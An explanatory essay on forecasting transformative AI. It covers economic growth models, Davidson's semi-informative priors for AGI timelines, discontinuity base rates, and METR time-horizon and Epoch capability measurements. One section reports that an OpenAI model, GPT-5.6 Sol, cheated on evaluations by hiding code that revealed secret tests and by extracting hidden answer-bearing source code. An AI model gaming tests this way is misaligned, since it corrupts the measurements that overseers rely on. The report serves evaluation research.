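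Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, where Roodman worked, explains why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. After about 1880, richer people began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to a larger population. Theories based on this feedback predict that growth would stop rising soon afterwards, and it has been roughly constant since about 1900. World population growth peaked only in the 1960s, which may be why world product kept accelerating for longer. On this account, past acceleration is a reason to expect more only if something else restores the feedback, as AI that produces ideas might.

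Roodman is less sure that the acceleration is over. He argues that economists have no equally simple theory of steady growth, and that standard models produce it only by assuming that some inputs grow at a constant rate. American population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7% a year over two centuries, yet growth per person hardly changed. The steady period could therefore be a long pause in the acceleration. Davidson's account seems stronger because it identifies what changed, but one century of steady growth cannot rule out a pause.

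### Growth in steps

The economist Robin Hanson offers another way to read the record. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world product as a few modes of growth, each with its own constant rate. A new mode begins as a tiny part of the economy and grows until it dominates. His preferred version has three:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Growth in world product |
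|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4900 BCE | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | at least 590-fold |

Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the previous growth mode. If the next speed-up resembles an earlier one, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his December 2000 revision, Hanson writes that the record "weakly suggests" that such a mode might appear within a century.

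The historical evidence for this estimate is weak. It comes from only three earlier speed-ups, one of which is based on comparing hunting economies with the growth of animal brains. The estimate also depends heavily on the formula that joins the growth modes. A plain sum of four exponentials fits nearly as well as the preferred version, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%, but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. The timing is even less certain. The preferred version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996 under one rule for how long a mode lasts, and in 2067, 2075 or 2120 under another.

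Hanson tested both versions on data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the version he prefers predicted 22-fold. The preferred version can also be tested on the years since he wrote. Its fitted values imply that world product would grow about 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, but in Roodman's data it only doubled. Part of the gap may be because Hanson's data include an allowance for improvements in the quality of goods.

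Hanson's model fits the past much better than a smooth superexponential curve, whose average error was 10% and which reached infinity in 2004. Some of that advantage comes simply from having more adjustable parameters. The steady growth of the last hundred years counts against Roodman's equation, but in Hanson's model steady growth is normal between transitions, so it is little evidence about whether another transition will come.

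### What a probability of 10⁻⁶⁹ means

Roodman's 10⁻⁶⁹ is the probability of no explosion if his equation is true and his best estimates are exact. Even within the model, the figure is very imprecise, with a standard error nearly 50 times the estimate. A much larger uncertainty is whether the equation is true. When Roodman fitted it to world population, the probability of no explosion was 7 × 10⁻⁸³ and the median explosion date was 2175, even though population growth had already been falling for half a century. The equation can therefore imply that an explosion is nearly certain in a series that has already stopped accelerating.

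The overall probability has to include other models:

P(no explosion) = P(model) × 10⁻⁶⁹ + P(other models) × P(no explosion | other models).

Output cannot become infinite, so "explosion" here means that growth becomes far faster before 2100 than it has ever been. Suppose a forecaster thinks Roodman's equation has a 10% chance of being a good guide to this century, and that an explosion has a 5% chance if it is not. The model puts the chance of no explosion at 10⁻⁶⁹, so her overall probability of an explosion is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%. If the model's figure were one in a thousand instead, her answer would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Her answer depends almost entirely on the 10% and the 5%, neither of which comes from the model.

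The long record is of limited help with the 10%. Roodman found the data about 10¹³ times more probable under his equation than under constant exponential growth, but few people believe the growth rate has been constant since 10,000 BCE. A more serious alternative is that the growth rate rose until the twentieth century and then levelled off. This model can match Roodman's over almost all of the past, and recent doubling times favour it.

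Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the model is incomplete, not as a prediction. He thinks it leaves out something that becomes important when growth is very fast, such as the time it takes to adopt new inventions or the limits of natural resources. In one simulation without random shocks, he added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes. Output took off as before, then collapsed to almost nothing when the resources ran out. He concludes that the world economy is less stable over the long run than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion, but thinks output could also plunge. This gives forecasters a reason to assign more probability to both extremes, but little information about when either would happen.

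## How can a probability be given to an event that has never happened?

A forecaster of a transformative event such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no past occurrences to fit, only a count of the years in which it did not happen. If the chance of AGI had been 1 in 10 every year, 64 years without it would have had a probability of about 0.1%, so the record rules out yearly chances that high. But that probability rises to 81% if the yearly chance is 1 in 300, and to 98% if it is 1 in 3,000. The record barely helps to choose between these two rates, so the estimate has to come mostly from the prior.

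Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) sets out a way to choose that prior. It defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and gave p a flat prior between 0 and 1. We can apply his method to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial and the arrival of AGI as a success.

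1. The likelihood of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The prior is flat, so the posterior has the same shape. Scaled to a total probability of 1, it is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the posterior mean of p, which is 1/(n + 2).
4. The chance that the next m trials all fail is ∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore m/(n + m + 1), a result known as the rule of succession. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises, as the philosopher John Norton recounts. Those years contain about 1.8 million days, so the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is about one in 1.8 million under the rule.

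Davidson counts failures from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. That gives 64 years without AGI by 2020. The chance of AGI in the next 16 years, to the end of 2036, is then 16/(64 + 16 + 1), or about 20%.

A flat prior is hard to defend because of what it implies for 1956. With no failures yet, the mean of p, the yearly chance of AGI, is one half, so the Dartmouth researchers should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. A forecaster at the time could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Under a flat prior, the only evidence against AGI arriving next year is that it has not arrived before. Sixty-four failures lower the yearly chance a great deal, but from a starting value that was far too high.

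### A prior with four inputs

Davidson replaces the flat prior with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

The numbers a and b act like observations made before the first real one: a virtual successes and b virtual failures. Laplace's flat prior has one of each. The first-trial probability, the chance assigned to the first unit of effort before any failure, is a/(a + b). Each real failure adds one to b. If we write the first-trial probability as 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

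1/(N + n/a).

A forecaster therefore has to choose four things:

- **The first-trial probability** expresses how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried.
- **The number of virtual successes** controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Fewer virtual successes mean a less confident prior and a faster fall.
- **The start date** determines which failures count.
- **The definition of a trial** might be a year, or a given amount of research or computation.

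His central case for calendar years uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, and a start date of 1956. The first two imply 299 virtual failures, and the years from 1956 to 2020 add 64 observed failures. The chance that AGI does not arrive in the 16 years after 2020 is therefore (299 + 64)/(299 + 64 + 16), or 363/379, and the chance that it does is 16/379, about 4%.

After 64 years without AGI, a forecaster with this prior assigns a probability of 1/364 to AGI in the next year. Seven more years without AGI would lower that only to 1/371, since she expected from the outset to wait about 300 years. Her probability of AGI by 2036 would fall further, from 16/379 to 9/379, but mainly because nine years would remain instead of sixteen.

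The first-trial probability matters far more than the other inputs:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% |

With the first-trial probability at 1/300, halving the number of virtual successes lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%, and moving the start date to 2000 raises it to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BCE, because people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year today. Weighting years by technological progress reduces the seven millennia before 1956 to about 139 modern years and gives an estimate of 3.1%.

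Decades of failed attempts to build AGI are strong evidence against extreme optimism, but they give little support to the argument that AGI must be very unlikely soon. The failures reduce the yearly chance under Laplace's rule from 1/2 to 1/66, but they reduce a sceptic's only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064. A very low estimate for 2036 therefore has to come from a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries.

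### Where 1/300 comes from

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson uses reference classes, which are sets of cases similar enough to AGI to supply a base rate.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
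| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list omits fields that failed, so his cautious estimate is only a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort. The second class is a check on the method, because if every ambitious project got a high first-trial probability, the model would predict far more transformative technologies per decade than anyone expects. The limit from the third class assumes that history contains two developments on this scale. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI.

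Davidson settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, perhaps higher, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. Critics have good reason to focus on the choice of reference classes, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method, lists among its most important parts. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would give a much lower figure. Davidson argues for excluding them because AGI is the central aim of a serious research field, most experts think it possible, and human brains already show that general intelligence can exist.

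That seems enough to distinguish AGI from alchemy, but not to determine a specific probability. The record of failures does not help much either. If a forecaster in 1956 had given equal weight to 1/100 and 1/1,000, the 64 failures would have moved the weights only to 39% and 61%.

### Counting research or computation instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than a year in 1960. In a second version of the model, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. He assumes that AI research grows by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each calendar year counts as about 2.5 years of growth at the ordinary rate. The 64 past years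 become 159 and the 16 future years become 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Here he has to guess how much progress a given increase buys. One of his methods assumes that five doublings of computation are worth one doubling of total research. Others start from biology. The amount needed for AGI might lie between 10²¹ operations, enough to run a human brain for about two weeks, and 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation that evolution performed in the nervous systems of our ancestors. Suppose 80% of the probability is spread evenly over these 20 powers of ten, or 4% each. By 2020 the largest training run had passed about 2.5 of them. If the largest run grew by another 3.3 powers of ten by 2036, the chance of AGI would be

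(3.3 × 4%)/(100% − 2.5 × 4%) ≈ 15%.

Under this last method, unlike Laplace's rule, each failure makes the next step more likely to succeed, because the range has an end.

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The figures in the last row are higher partly because its central and high estimates already put half the weight on a late start.

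Davidson combines the versions by giving each an initial weight and updating the weights with Bayes' theorem. The probability of no AGI by 2020 was 82% in the calendar-year version and 65% in the researcher-year version. If the two started with equal weights, their weights would now be 56% and 44%.

He starts with 30% on each type of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. Impossibility needs a separate probability because, under any beta prior, an endless series of trials is certain to succeed eventually. Laplace's rule likewise gives no probability to the claim that the sun will *always* rise, however many sunrises we have seen. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that gives such claims some probability, as *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* describes.

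Davidson's overall estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He got the low end of the range by combining several cautious inputs and the high end by combining several bold ones, so the range is not a credible interval.

Some of the inputs have already changed. His central case assumes that by 2036 the largest training run will cost $1 billion and computation will be 100 times cheaper. That run would use about 22,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, a language model that cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training computation has since grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, it would reach his 2036 level in a little over six years instead of sixteen. A forecaster who counts computation would have expected AGI sooner if she had foreseen this growth, but she should also have lowered her estimate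 faster as ever larger systems fell short of AGI.

### How evidence of progress should change the estimate

Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and were told each year only how much research and computation had gone into AI and whether AGI existed. His 8% is therefore a 2021 estimate that deliberately ignores everything AI systems could do. Forecasters can use it as a prior, then update it by looking at the systems.

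She might learn from them, for example, that AGI will not arrive in the next few years. The model does not include this information, and it treats AGI as at least as likely to arrive in the coming year as in any later one. When Davidson assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

Signs of rapid progress push the other way. By Bayes' theorem,

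new odds = old odds × P(evidence | AGI by 2036) / P(evidence | no AGI by 2036).

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4.6% probability that AGI arrives by 2036, which is odds of about 0.048. If the progress she then observes is five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not, the odds rise to 0.24, a probability of 19%. If it is 20 times as likely, the probability rises to 49%. If it is half as likely, because progress has been disappointing, the probability falls to 2.4%. These ratios are made up for illustration, and most of the effort in a real forecast goes into estimating the actual ratio.

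She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. In versions of the model that count computation, its growth has already raised the prior, so the ratio should reflect only progress that is surprising given that growth. Davidson thinks a direct extrapolation is more useful than his model if she can measure both how far away the goal is and how fast it is getting closer. His example is the number of transistors on a chip, and forecasts based on measured AI capability are attempts at something similar.

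### Does the chance stay the same?

In the basic model, every trial has the same true chance of success, and only the forecaster's estimate of that chance falls with each failure. If each trial is a calendar year, AGI is more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later one, which is absurd if AGI requires a long series of discoveries.

Davidson replies with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own beta prior. He chooses the first-trial probabilities so that the chance of AGI within 100 years stays at 25%. The chance of AGI in a given year then starts near zero and rises for some decades. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100. This happens because the model moves probability from the first decades, which have already passed, to later ones.

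This works only as long as the forecaster does not know how many achievements are missing. Suppose she knew in 2020 that two were still missing, each after 64 years of effort, and gave each a first-trial probability of 1/100. Each would have a 9% chance of being achieved by 2036, and there would be a 0.8% chance of achieving both. This figure is very low because the model assumes the achievements are independent, and it may be too low. In such a model, even if researchers had solved 997 of 1,000 problems, the forecaster would learn nothing about the last three.

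### Dividing time differently

The probability given by Laplace's rule depends on the length of each trial. For AGI in the first ten years of research, it is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. After 64 years of failure, trial length hardly matters, and the probability of AGI in the next 16 years is between 19.5% and 20% for all three lengths.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a correction that removes the trials altogether. One way to derive it is to suppose that the event arrives at an unknown constant rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing nothing in T years is e^(−λT). With a flat prior over λ, the posterior is Te^(−λT), and the chance of at least one event in the next t years is

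t/(T + t).

With T = 64 and t = 16, this is 16/80, or 20%. The formula no longer depends on the length of a trial, but it gives even higher probabilities at the start, with the chance of AGI within any period approaching 100% as T approaches zero.

A low first-trial probability solves both problems. If Davidson's forecaster switches from years to months, her 299 virtual failures become 3,588 and the estimate for 2036 stays at 4.2%. In the continuous version, his central case is equivalent to setting T at 364 instead of 64, which amounts to assuming that AI research had already failed for 300 years by 1956. A forecaster can therefore replace an earlier start date with a lower first-trial probability and get the same forecast.

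### An event with blurred edges

These models require a record of which trials failed. It is clear whether the sun rose, but "virtually any cognitive task" has no sharp boundary, and people may disagree for years about whether a system meets that standard.

Disagreement about what counts as AGI can affect the forecast more than everything else in it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 4.2% chance of arriving by 2036 if it does not exist yet, but thinks there is a 10% chance that whoever judges the question will decide it already exists. Her probability is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.042, or about 14%, and 10 percentage points of that come from uncertainty about the definition.

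The first-trial probability is vague in the same way. One person might read "virtually any" as 90% of tasks and another as 99.9%. The 90% milestone could come many years before the 99.9% one and cannot come after it, so its probability must be at least as high. Yet both people would use the same reference classes and arrive at 1/300. Davidson accepts that his method may not respond to small changes in the definition.

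A forecaster can reduce the problem by naming a test, a passing score and a judge in advance. This gives her a clear record of failures, but a system might pass the test without changing the economy, or the reverse. She therefore also needs to estimate how likely the event she cares about is, both if a system passes the test and if none does.

### One probability or several?

One academic reviewer of the report objected to expressing so much ignorance as a single number. A coin we know is fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half for heads, although we know much more about the first. The reviewer preferred keeping a set of probability distributions, each with a weight, and choosing the action whose worst weighted regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded.

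The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose paying for safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not paying is worth 1 either way. Under one of five equally weighted distributions AGI is near, and under the other four it is far off. The average value of paying is 3/5, less than the 1 from not paying, so a government that maximises expected value does not pay. But the regret from not paying could be 2, while the regret from paying is at most 1, so a government that minimises the worst regret pays.

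A Bayesian can answer that a single prior does capture the difference between the coins, because ten heads in a row would greatly change our view of the unknown coin but not of the fair one. Similarly, two forecasters who share a first-trial probability of 1/300 but use different numbers of virtual successes will update by different amounts after the same failures. However, this helps only if more data arrive before the decision. Someone who must act now and sees only "8%" can't tell that reasonable inputs give anything from 1% to 18%, so the estimate should come with the range, whichever decision rule she uses.

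### Sudden jumps in other technologies

An unprecedented event could also come from a sudden jump in an otherwise steady trend. A large enough jump could take AI past a threshold decades earlier than extrapolation would predict. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* searched the history of technology for such jumps and measured each one in years of earlier progress. It classed a jump as substantial if it equalled at least 10 years of progress, and as large if it equalled more than 100. Early nuclear weapons, for example, were a jump of about 6,000 years, according to Discover Magazine.

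The investigation covered 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. Seventeen of the jumps were in just two measures of the size of Royal Navy battleships. Many were uncertain because their size depends on how one extrapolates the earlier trend. Grace (2020) counts ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century, and another five that produced a jump of 10 to 100 years.

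These counts are not a base rate, because AI Impacts mostly studied cases that looked discontinuous and had offered $50 to $500 for good examples. The project treats its results as a loose upper bound. If its 38 trends averaged a century each (an assumption for illustration only), ten clear large jumps would mean one per 380 years of trend, or about a 4% chance in any 16 years. The rate for ordinary technologies should be lower.

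*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a much higher figure, 32%, but this is the share of technologies with a jump at some point in their history. A member of the AI Impacts investigation commented on the post that the two studies had eight technologies in common. Excluding one doubtful case, AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the other seven. Although this suggests an even higher share, the commenter argued that the true base rate is substantially lower, because a category as broad as robotics contains many separate trends and is counted if any one of them jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate for all technologies extremely low and finds no convincing argument that AI should exceed it.

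Measuring jumps in years also makes the rate hard to transfer to AI. A 100-year jump multiplies performance by e^(100μ), where μ is the log growth rate. Performance rises about 1,100-fold if μ is 0.07 a year, the median rate of improvement among Farmer and Lafond's technologies, and about 10¹⁵-fold at the Moore's-law pace of 0.35. An improvement can therefore count as a "large discontinuity" in a slow technology but be much too small to count as one in computing. For AI, a forecaster would do better to estimate how often comparable series have jumped by a given factor, such as ten, and add jumps of that size to her model as rare shocks.

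## How is AI capability turned into a time series?

The direct extrapolation that Davidson prefers requires a measure of AI capability. Engineers can count transistors, but capability has no natural unit, so researchers have to build one from test results.

### Why benchmark scores make poor series

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and an AI system's score is usually the share it gets right. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a benchmark can only compare systems that fall somewhere in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older and easier test.

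A forecaster can fit an S-curve to the scores on one benchmark, since the maximum score is known, and predict when systems will reach it. But she cannot use that curve to predict progress after that date. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and researchers then move to harder ones, where scores start low again. A system that scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one has not got worse, so she cannot simply join the two series.

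Two projects have built longer scales. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Epoch AI estimates a common scale for many benchmarks.

### Tasks and human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the AI system works. When AI systems complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than people.

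The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. It includes 66 very short software actions, 157 longer tasks from a collection called HCAST, and five AI research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. The tasks take humans from about a second to 30 hours, and a program scores every attempt.

METR finds how long the tasks take humans by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. These people are new to the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

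METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. The share is much higher for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the collection, it had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Both timings and estimates are noisy. METR later estimated that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

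### From pass rates to hours

METR runs each system several times on every task and fits a logistic regression:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so p is one half. METR estimates h and β separately for each system by maximum likelihood, weighting each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family.

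Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and its 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.6. The fitted curve gives it a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 82% for a one-hour task, 60% for a six-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. If its horizon doubled with the same slope, its odds of success on every task would rise by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

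METR bootstraps its intervals by resampling task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals describe how much h would vary with another set of similar tasks. They aren't credible intervals, because the method uses no prior. They also leave out errors in the human times.

### The measured values

These are the January 2026 estimates for some leading systems:

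| System | Released | 50% horizon, minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 3–10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The most recent of these values are somewhat too high. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The procedure had included a penalty on β², which is equivalent to a normal prior on the slope centred on zero. A slope of zero would mean that task length made no difference to success, so this prior made all the curves too shallow. A better prior would pull each slope towards the average for all systems. METR tried this and found that stronger pulls gave better predictions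 for tasks left out of the fit, so the best version gave every system the same slope.

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Few tasks are long enough to test such a system, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of method. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of the five RE-Bench problems. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers it by up to 35%. In one test, METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record on short tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

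In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. It has since built longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, AI systems designed new evaluations for AI, none of which METR's staff found useful.

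A horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. In METR's later summary of the results, horizons were similar to the main series in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. A forecaster who uses the main series is therefore forecasting performance on self-contained, automatically scored software and research tasks.

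### One system, three horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

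| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the interval around the lowest value is only eight times its lower end. A forecaster who used 11.3 hours with its published interval would treat the scoring rule as certain and leave out the largest source of uncertainty. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

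### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index uses no human times. It builds on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which treats whole benchmarks as the questions:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the capability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

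An invented example shows how this puts two benchmarks on one scale when a system has been tested on both. Suppose α is 1 for both benchmarks and the old one has difficulty 0. System X scores 90% on the old benchmark, so its capability is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. X scores 20% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2.2 + ln(0.8/0.2), or 3.6. System Y is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 60%, so its capability is 4.0. Y would therefore score about 98% on the old benchmark.

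Ho and colleagues fitted their model to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of all possible system-benchmark pairs. They used least squares with a small penalty, not a full Bayesian model. Their error bars show how far an estimate can move before the fit gets 5% worse, so they are not credible intervals.

The main drawback is that the numbers have no meaning outside the scale. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the difficulty of WinoGrande at 0 and its slope at 1, which gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. The published index uses a different scaling. A manager can picture a three-hour task, but she can interpret a capability of 2.65 only by comparing it with those of other models. For example, GPT-5's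 lead over GPT-4 is about twice as large as o1-mini's.

To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85). The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 180 minutes, between METR's older estimate of 138 and its newer one of 214. Converting the index to hours also brings in the errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people.

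A single number also hides differences between systems. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Google models showed the opposite pattern. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially uncertain because few systems score well on them yet, and any S-curve is hard to fit from early data.

### What does a doubling mean?

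METR's formula assumes that the difficulty of a task for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. If so, every doubling of the horizon represents the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time increases:

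ln(p/(1 − p)) = A − βf(log₂ t).

A is the system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty in the same way for every system. A second version of the model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and the results of repeated runs on one task to be correlated. In the data, a system gets the same result on every run of a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on eight tasks.

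The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. To take a hypothetical figure, if the curve were one-fifth as steep in the flat region as elsewhere, the gain in ability that doubles the horizon once elsewhere would double it five times there.

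Nguyen and Fithian checked their models by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest, in rotation. Both versions scored better on all 12 accuracy measures than a logistic regression with one slope for all systems. That regression had beaten METR's original method on 11 of the 12. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The result seems reliable for these tasks, but another set of tasks might not have the same flat stretch.

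They also found that their estimates of ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizons do. A forecaster could therefore treat METR's series as a measure of ability expressed in hours. In a state-space model, she could treat ability as the hidden quantity that grows over time, and convert it to hours only at the end. To forecast when the horizon will reach a month, however, she would need to know f far beyond the longest task in the data. The horizon could leap with little improvement in ability if f has another flat stretch there, or stall while ability kept improving if f is steep.

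### Estimating human times from AI results

New human timings are expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to infer them from which AI systems succeed at which tasks. They combined METR's original 170 tasks with four other benchmarks in coding, machine learning, cybersecurity and office work. Their model is

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is a system's ability, b is a task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Unlike METR and Epoch AI, they used a Bayesian fit with hierarchical priors and simulated the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes Gibbs sampling.

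The estimated difficulties of METR's tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues used this fitted line to predict human times for the other benchmarks. On the cybersecurity tasks, excluding those that no AI system had solved, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded times.

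Liu and colleagues' top-ranked system, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a horizon of about two hours, and the horizon doubled about every six months. They describe this as independent confirmation of METR's trend, but it is only partly independent, because METR's human times set the scale and METR's tasks are part of the data. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was higher, at over five hours. Liu and colleagues' wider mix of tasks may explain some of the gap.

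### How much of the evidence is independent?

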